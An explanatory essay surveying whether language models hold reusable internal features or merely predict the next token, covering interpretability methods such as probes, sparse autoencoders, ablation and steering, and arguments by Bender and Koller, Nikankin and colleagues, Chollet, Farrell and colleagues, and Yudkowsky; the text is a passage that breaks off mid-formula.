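# Do language models store reusable features or only predict the next token?

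## What next-token prediction is and what is meant by a feature

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model by having it predict each piece of an enormous body of human writing from the pieces before it. They adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the piece that came next.

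Some people think that a language model only predicts the next token, and that its output, however fluent, reflects statistics about which words tend to follow which. Others hold that a model trained on the writing of millions of people stores general features, such as "this passage is in French" or "this review is hostile", which it can reuse in tasks very different from the text it learned them from. They also think people can draw on these features more fully than any single author could. Much of the disagreement is about the words "predict" and "feature", which both have fairly exact technical meanings.

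### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is usually a short word or part of one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. Most use some form of byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. According to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a typical vocabulary has on the order of 100,000 entries, and inside the model a token is its number in that list.

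Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. At the start, this vector depends only on the token and its place in the sequence. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

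The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to the current one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the word "bank". When "water", "mud" and "fish" appear nearby, attention can bring in the information the model needs to treat the word as a riverbank. The other layers, called feedforward layers or MLPs, work on each position separately and contain the units that people usually call neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the total of all the exponentiated scores.

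In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which computes its next-token scores directly from the current token's initial vector. Because it has access only to that token, the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another. After "Barack", for example, it favours "Obama". The debate over reusable features is therefore mainly about what a model's layers add to these statistics.

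### The loss

Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. For one token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss.

In this example, each word of the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" counts as one token. A model might give the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

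| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The capital | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The capital of | Germany | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The capital of Germany | is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The capital of Germany is | Berlin | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The losses add up to 9.54, an average of 1.91 per token. Most of that comes from "capital" and "Germany", which no reader could have guessed either. A model with no knowledge of geography might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.05, which would raise the average to 2.49. Knowledge of the world therefore does affect the loss, though in this sentence it changes only one of the five terms.

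Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.000072, the probability of the whole continuation after "The", and the negative logarithm of that product is again 9.54. This follows from the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating a document one token at a time is therefore statistically equivalent to generating it as a whole. Working token by token does not, by itself, restrict a model to short-range patterns.

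### Base models, post-training and temperature

A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a question, a base model may answer it, but it may also add more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers continue training the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of outputs that human raters prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that both procedures change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so post-training is not a separate filter on top of an unchanged base model.

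The phrase "next-token predictor" only partly describes a post-trained model. The model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, but those probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a text from the training data would continue, because they also reflect what raters preferred or reward signals reinforced.

Temperature is a setting used when sampling from a trained model. The program divides all the logits by the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the four probabilities from the "thanks for" example become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero the program picks "all" every time. At 2, they flatten to about 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. Temperature doesn't change the weights, so Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples produced at a given setting.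 A bland answer may result from a low temperature and so be weak evidence of what the model could have written.

### Features as directions

Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report that researchers typically mean a property of the input that humans can interpret, though some would include properties that humans cannot. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and tentatively favour a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron.

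Most researchers treat a feature as a direction in a model's activations, usually in the residual stream. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, unlike weights, which are the same for every input. The idea goes back to work on word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. The claim that features in general are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It is supported by a good deal of evidence but has not been proven.

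Suppose a residual stream has only three numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one, stands for "this text is in French". The strength of the feature in an activation vector is the vector's projection onto that direction, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the vector (2, 5, 1) the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the feature is present with strength 2. For (−4, 5, 3) it is −2.4 + 0 + 2.4 = 0, so the feature is absent, even though none of the three numbers is zero. The feature's strength therefore can't be read from any one number alone. A layer inside the model can read the feature in the same way, because multiplying by a weight matrix computes many such projections at once.

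Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. As a result, each active feature also registers faintly as several others. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at the same time.

### How researchers find and test features

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. To look for sentiment, they run the model on sentences labelled positive or negative, record the vectors, and fit one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. They then test the probe on sentences they held back. The fitted weights form a direction, so a successful probe yields a candidate feature. However, a flexible probe can learn the task itself instead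 of detecting what the model already represents. To check for this, researchers commonly train a second probe on randomised labels. If it does nearly as well, the first score means little. The more serious limit, which Ferrando and colleagues emphasise, is that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation. The model may never use the information that the probe detects.

A probe needs labels, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way round this. It is a second network that takes an activation vector *x* and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

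*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is a strength of zero or more, and *b* is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. If the model packs many features into few dimensions, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions might separate them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary entries were much more specific, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, according to Anthropic,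 the AI company where the work took place. But the reconstruction always leaves some error, and researchers still dispute whether the entries are real parts of a model.

Ablation tests whether the model uses a feature by removing it and comparing the output before and after. For the vector (2, 5, 1) from above, subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), whose projection onto the "French" direction is zero. Researchers can also replace a component's activation with its average over many inputs or with its value on a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the prompt is "Rome is in", and substituting one component's activation from "Paris is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". They also cite work in which erasing part-of-speech information made a model's predictions much worse, which is evidence of use that a probe could not have provided. An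 ablation with little effect does not prove that the model doesn't use the feature, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss. Large effects also need careful interpretation, because crude removal can push activations outside their normal range.

Steering instead adds a feature. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (−4, 5, 3) gives (−2.2, 5, 5.4), which raises the projection onto the feature's direction from 0 to 3. The later layers then work from the altered vector. In an experiment that Ferrando and colleagues describe, researchers found a sentiment direction and made the model write text of the opposite sentiment by subtracting multiples of that direction from the residual stream. Steering shows that a direction can influence what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

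### Four claims in one question

To say that a language model "stores reusable features" and does more than predict is to run together four claims.

The surplus claim is that the model holds features beyond what it needs to predict the next token. At the word "Berlin", for instance, its activations might record that the text is a school quiz, even though the next token is a full stop either way. The reuse claim is that a single feature serves many contexts. For example, one direction for hostility helps the model both classify a review and continue a quarrel in a novel. The pooling claim is that a model combines more knowledge than any one author of its training text had. The elicitation claim is that people can extract what the model stores by prompting, further training or steering.

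Any of these claims can be true without the others. A lookup table that held every published sentence, and returned the rest of a sentence when someone typed its opening words, would pool more than any author knew but contain no features. A small model trained only on one writer's letters might reuse a feature for irony on every page, each time because irony helps to predict the very next word. That would be reuse without surplus or pooling. A model could also have surplus without reuse, if it carries forward information that matters only twenty tokens later and only in one kind of text. And a model might hold a fact from an obscure manual that no known prompt elicits. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and a probe that finds a surprising property in the activations does not support the idea that users can draw on it.

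None of the four contradicts the statement that a language model predicts the next token, and nobody in the debate denies that it outputs next-token probabilities. The dispute is over the words "mere", "just" and "only". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts the description but objects to "just". It compares the claim to calling a model just a number cruncher because its hardware performs only arithmetic, which would leave out what the arithmetic is for. Lin similarly agrees that the slogan describes how base models are trained, but considers it an incomplete account of what systems built on them can do. Beckmann and Queloz argue that knowing the task a model is trained on gives us little information about how it performs that task. For example, a model could predict text by counting word sequences or by tracking what the text is about.

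*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* shows that if some test can tell a model's continuations of a given length from real ones, the model's next-token loss can be lowered further. A next-token predictor whose loss cannot be lowered in this way must therefore also get longer stretches right, as far as such tests can detect. The theorem covers only the model's output, though, and two models could write equally convincing text using quite different internal computations.

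## The case that a language model is only a next-token predictor

Language models output token probabilities, but people who call them mere next-token predictors usually mean more than that. Some mean that text alone cannot teach a model what words mean. Others mean that a model's internal mechanisms are a collection of shallow patterns that don't generalize much. The first claim comes from linguists and rests on an argument in principle, while researchers can check the second by looking inside a model.

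### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) give the fullest statement of the argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*. If someone says "Open the window!", *e* is the string of words and *i* is the speaker's wish that the listener open a particular window.

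One argument for this view starts from the premise that a language model's training data consist only of form, meaning the text itself. The second premise is that form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out which intents or objects it goes with. The argument concludes that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, whatever its design and however much text it is trained on.

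Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similarly worded messages. A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and has nothing useful to say. They gave a similar prompt to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and one of its five answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

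Bender and Koller also consider the objection that a large enough body of text might be sufficient. They reply that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A system that had learned general features could combine them to answer a message it had never seen. Whether models have such features is therefore relevant to the argument, even though Bender and Koller present it as independent of how any particular model works.

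*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about the costs and social harms of very large models, introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot". They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how those forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". They argue that its text has no basis in a communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The text seems coherent because readers are used to inferring what a speaker intends, even when there is no speaker.

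Both papers also cite experiments on BERT, a Google model from 2018. BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension until researchers added versions of the examples with one part negated, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer. Its score then fell to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on how much the two sentences overlapped, and it scored well below chance on examples that researchers had designed to make this shortcut fail.

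The description of a stochastic parrot combines a claim about meaning with a claim about mechanism. Bender and Koller's argument, if it works, supports the claim about meaning ("without any reference to meaning") but not the claim about mechanism ("haphazardly stitching together"). They accept that models learn subject–verb agreement, something like grammatical structure, and which words are similar in meaning. They call this a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. A person could therefore accept their whole argument and still believe that models store reusable features. For example, a model could have a direction for "this text is in French" without any information about what French words refer to, because the direction classifies text by its resemblance to other text.

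### A bag of heuristics

The strongest evidence for the claim about mechanism comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) chose arithmetic because a model could do it in two clearly different ways, by memorising sums from its training data or by learning a general procedure like column addition. They studied four pretrained models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt, such as "226 − 68 =", used one of the four basic operations and numbers small enough to be single tokens. To find the mechanism behind correct answers, they used only prompts that the model got right.

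The researchers first looked for the components that affect the model's answer. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation at a time with its value on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component counted if the swap made 158, the correct answer, less likely or 38, the other prompt's answer, more likely. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads (the separate units that make up attention layers) were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty. The main heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit of heads and feedforward layers with its average activation, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct token.

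Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many of them follow a recognisable rule. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when a number has a certain pattern of digits, or when the two numbers are equal, in which case a subtraction neuron may favour "0". The team compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that fit each rule, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

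Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. As a simplified example, suppose that one neuron selects results from 150 to 180, another selects those that end in 8, and a third selects those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The range leaves 31 candidates. The last digit reduces these to 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 has the right remainder. In the real model, each neuron raises some scores slightly, and the model outputs the correct token if that token has the highest total.

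To test whether the model relies on these rules, the team switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the rule, and generally by less on other prompts. The drop was not larger partly because several other rules apply to each prompt. The team also switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a particular prompt, which did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

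The rules also seem to be the model's main method from early in training. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in training, and the team examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest they found to be good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The rules built up gradually. At every stage, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, which suggests the model had no other method that worked well.

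Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. This supports the deflationary view because it shows that a skill that looks general can rest on heuristics that leave gaps. Those gaps appear in the model's errors. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons boosted the correct token slightly less in total.

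The study is weaker evidence against reusable features. Among subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300, 4,216 have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron that detected that range perfectly would be reused across thousands of prompts, though within a narrow task. Reuse across operations is partial, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule, and they acknowledge that human categories may not match the model's own. They also point out that column addition needs separate digits, whereas these models process "226" as one token, so a model that processes single digits might work differently. Every prompt required the answer as the next token, so the experiment did not test what a model can do when it writes out its working, as current reasoning models do.

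### The training task and the mechanism

In public debate, people usually assert the deflationary view without citing experiments. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. Kelsey Piper quotes him in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), published in the magazine *The Argument*. She calls such claims "highbrow misinformation" because people word them to be rarely false but always misleading. A reader replied under the article with a more careful argument than Harper's, which is also harder to answer. The reader said that models are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training only shifts the predicted probabilities and almost all the information is already in the base model.

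In February 2026, Scott Alexander discussed Piper's article in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the slogan confuses levels of description. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". For a language model, AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds roughly to predictive coding. Alexander concludes that at the level where a model is a predictor, a person is one too. If a person who learned this way can really be adding, the training task alone doesn't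 show that a model isn't.

Alexander's main example is a study by Anthropic researchers of how Claude predicts line breaks, which requires tracking how many characters are already in the line. Claude represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. This avoids needing a separate feature for each possible count, about a hundred for a line of a hundred characters, and is more precise than a single feature that grows with the count. Claude then compares the count with the expected line length by an operation similar to rotating the curve. Alexander admits that he only partly understands the details, but he argues that the model doesn't simply look up what tends to follow the previous token, even when its task is literally to predict the next one.

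This is a good reply to anyone who infers "it only predicts" from "it was trained to predict", but it doesn't show that general features exist. A program that counts word sequences is also built to predict, and it contains only counts. The line-break study does provide evidence about a mechanism, but the character count is directly useful for predicting line breaks, and the study, as Alexander describes it, gives no reason to think that Claude uses the count for anything else.

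The comparison with people doesn't answer Bender and Koller either. A child predicts sights and sounds and can act on the world to see what happens, while a base model predicts text. Bender and Koller cite a finding that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a live speaker but not from television. If these findings apply to machines, it matters what a system predicts and whether it can interact with anyone. They may not apply, because a language model reads far more text than any child hears. Alexander recognises that tokens differ from sense data, but he leaves the objection for later.

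Beckmann and Queloz agree that we can infer little about a model's method from its training task, but they also offer evidence about the method, beginning with grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, its performance on new examples can rise abruptly, sometimes to near perfection, while the network becomes simpler inside. If the network were only counting sequences on a larger scale, it would be hard to explain why it suddenly got better and simpler at the same time.

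They then distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature connects many descriptions of the same thing, such as the different ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces a set of memorised cases with a circuit that computes the rule behind them.

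Grokking shows that training can produce a general rule, but not that a large language model has one for any particular task. Nikankin and colleagues note that researchers have found clean algorithms for arithmetic mostly in small, specialised models, and that it is unclear whether they exist in large general ones. In Pythia, the heuristics accumulated without a sudden switch. Beckmann and Queloz themselves hold that models can run several mechanisms in parallel for one task, which they regard as radically unlike human understanding. They also concede that a model will never learn a distinction that never helps it predict tokens. This supports the deflationary view that models hold no features beyond those useful for prediction, but a single feature could still be useful in thousands of contexts.

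### What post-training changes

Piper objects that the models people use have also been through post-training and are no longer pure text predictors. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, and it continued with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced more invented history. An instruction-tuned model attempts the poem, although the metre in Piper's example was clumsy. She also observes that a deployed model can write deliberately improbable text on request. She concludes that prediction is an ability such a model has and can even use to avoid likely text, and that almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the later training.

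She is right about deployed models, but her argument doesn't apply to the base model, and the disagreement is mainly about what the base model learns from next-token prediction. Her comparison also mixes two differences, because GPT-2 is both untuned and, as she says, a very weak predictor. Bender, Gebru and colleagues reproduce text that GPT-3, a much larger model OpenAI introduced in 2020, generated about a Russian mercenary group. GPT-3 kept to a question-and-answer format and stayed on topic, so a better text predictor can produce answers when the prompt resembles a page of questions and answers.

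Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly brings out those a base model already has. On either view, Piper's reply is not evidence that next-token prediction stores general features. Post-training did not create the features if the base model already had them, and if it did create them, they are little evidence of what prediction alone can do.

Piper also points to what models can now do. While she worked on the article, Claude read a screenshot of an error message from a video game she was modifying, found the cause and fixed it. This is strong evidence that such systems can do complicated work, but weaker evidence about how they do it, since a large and varied enough collection of heuristics might do the same.

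### What could refute the deflationary view

Bender and Koller's central claim is hard to refute by looking inside a model, because they define meaning as a relation to things outside language, and no pattern of activations is such a relation by itself. Even success at a task may not refute the claim. They acknowledge that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if models trained on separate texts in two languages translated as accurately as models trained on paired translations. But they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

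In an appendix, they prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That prediction was wrong. Four years later, Nikankin and colleagues studied pretrained models that could answer subtractions of three-digit numbers. A defender can still say that the models manipulate numerals without knowing what the numbers refer to.

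Claims about mechanism are easier to test. If language models mostly recombine sequences they have seen, they should fail when the wording is new but the underlying structure is familiar. If they rely on narrow rules, separate components should handle the same idea in French and in English, and removing one component should do little harm in the other language. A single feature that is active in both languages, and whose removal harms both, would count against this. If language models have no model of the world, their activations should not track the situation a text describes. Researchers could refute this by reading the situation from the activations and showing that editing it there changes the output to match, although such a model of the world might still be brittle. If a language model learns only what helps it predict the next token, its activations should contain nothing that is useful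 only later in the text.

A defender could call the new feature in any of these findings one more heuristic. To keep the view testable, they would have to say in advance how many unrelated contexts a rule can serve and still count as narrow.

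## The case that a language model pools what many authors knew

A language model learns to predict text written by millions of people, and nurses' notes, court judgments and computer code all adjust the same set of weights. Some people argue from this that the model pools its authors' knowledge. Some of them describe it as a store that holds what people have written in compressed form and returns parts of it on request. Others argue that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so training rewards abilities that no author had.

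### A database of programs

In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, the AI researcher François Chollet compares a language model to a database that people search by writing prompts. He begins with word2vec, a 2013 Google model. Training moved the vectors of words that often appear together closer to each other. Nobody had trained word2vec to handle gender or number, but adding a fixed vector to a word's vector could change its gender, as from "king" to "queen", and adding another could make it plural.

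Chollet treats each of these fixed vectors as a small function that the model learned as a by-product of arranging words in space. Word2vec had only one layer, so its functions were simple shifts. A transformer has dozens of layers and can learn much more complicated functions, which he calls vector programs. One such program might take a poem and return it in the style of Shakespeare. He thinks a large model holds millions of these programs, as well as facts about people, places and dates.

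A prompt works as the search query. If someone asks a model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" select the program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. Unlike an ordinary database, which has separate entries, this one is continuous, so "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of" selects a neighbouring program that behaves slightly differently and may work better or worse. Chollet therefore describes prompt engineering, the practice of trying different wordings, as a search through nearby programs. A user can also reach points between the things people have written, and so get out more than anyone put in. Some of the results are useful and some are false or meaningless, which is how he explains hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

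A vector program is a reusable feature, since one Shakespeare program would work on any poem. It would also be pooled, because the model would have built it from many people's writing. But Chollet offers this as a mental model and recommends keeping others in mind. Nobody has counted the millions of programs, and what looks like one program may be messier inside. For example, Nikankin and colleagues studied how models subtract and found many narrow rules that each raised some scores a little.

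Chollet also argues that a model doesn't understand its prompts, because a system that understood them would respond equally well to "rewrite" and "rephrase". This argument is weak because people's answers to survey questions also change with the wording, and we don't conclude from this that they didn't understand the questions.

### A cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, compares large models to institutions as well as to databases. It argues that they belong with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered.

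Farrell and colleagues mainly compare language models with prices. The price of copper reflects what thousands of miners, manufacturers and traders know about supply and demand, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of the details. The price is also lossy, meaning that nobody can recover from it everything that went into it. They think a language model is a similarly lossy summary of text. Unlike a library catalogue, it can also rework what it summarises, for example by condensing ornate prose into plain language. People retrieve the information by prompting, which takes background knowledge and ingenuity. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's outputs.

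The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), that a model estimates the probability distribution of text, and a prompt narrows that distribution to text that would follow the prompt. Most prompts appear nowhere in the training data. The model can still respond sensibly because it treats different-looking contexts as similar and combines what it learned from each, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose a beekeeper wants a letter applying for a job in a museum. Hardly anyone has written that letter, so the estimate has to be based on letters by other applicants and other writing about bees and museums. This process also loses information, because treating two contexts as similar means ignoring some of their differences.

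Shalizi also borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for an ability that belongs to a living person and "intellect" for the stored, shared products of that ability. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people who could never have invented it use it. Shalizi thinks models give people access to the intellect stored in the formulas, templates and conventions of many traditions.

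This is why Farrell and colleagues deny that a large model is an intelligent agent. An agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds new models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. A language model, as they describe it, only samples text. They think it hallucinates because it has no conception of truth or falsity, and they don't expect more data or computing power to change this. Shalizi adds that telling a model to be an agent only makes its output resemble text that would follow a description of an agent. Farrell and colleagues accept that some future artificial system could be an agent, but they think people mistake models for agents much as people talk about markets and states as if these had minds.

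The argument fits base models better than post-trained ones. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. A model trained not to swear will often change the punchline. Farrell and colleagues see human ratings as another way for human judgement to enter the model. This view is less convincing when the reward in reinforcement learning comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

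Whether a model is an agent is a separate question from whether it pools knowledge. A card catalogue brings together the work of thousands of authors but has no goals, while a thermostat has a goal, in a minimal sense, and pools nothing. Farrell and colleagues could therefore be right about pooling even if they are wrong about agency.

### When predicting is harder than writing

The other version of the view starts from the training task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet would take more intelligence than any of its writers had. His reason is that predicting a particular text can be harder than writing it. He was responding to the idea that a model trained on human text can become no smarter than the people who wrote it.

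Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. One line might read "4891, 67, 73". The writer chose 67 and 73 and multiplied them, which is easy. The model gets 4891 first and must factor it to predict what follows. If every line uses two-digit primes in random order, a model that can't factor might give each of the 21 two-digit primes the same probability, for a loss of 3.04 on the first prime. A model that can factor would divide its probability between 67 and 73, for a loss of 0.69. Training therefore rewards factoring even if the writer couldn't do it. With large primes, multiplying remains easy, but factoring becomes so hard that Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't manage it. He needs the example only to show that a predictor may need abilities the writer lacked.

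The same applies to hashes. A hash function turns text into a scrambled string that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of these strings, each followed by the text it came from. An imitator could make up similar pairs by choosing a text and computing its hash, but a predictor given only the string has to recover the particular text behind it.

Yudkowsky also considers ordinary writing, such as the results section of a scientific paper or a news story. The writers only had to observe what happened and record it, and perhaps none of them could have predicted it. He quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who don't understand a new disease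 and write case notes about bat farmers who arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. A model could predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to become very accurate it would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

A model trained on text full of errors has to predict which errors a particular writer will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. Writers can also spend hours on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed number of steps per token. He concludes that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do. If he is right, the features inside a model may not correspond to anything the people who wrote its training text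 had in mind.

### People against models at guessing the next token

People who write well might still predict text badly if the two tasks are so different. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this with an online game. Sixty players guessed web text one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million weights, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

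Part of the gap may exist because players hadn't studied how the models split words into tokens. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removes many rare names, which models may be unusually good at predicting.

Training rewards a model for giving the real next token a high probability, not just for ranking it first, so the researchers also estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 20 means a predictor is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. It isn't practical for people to write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 had generated. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given token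 was the real one. An answer of 80% meant they considered that token four times as likely as the other.

Such ratios are enough to recover a probability. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is how likely a person finds token *x* compared with the true token *y*, the probability they give to *y* is

*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*, *y*)

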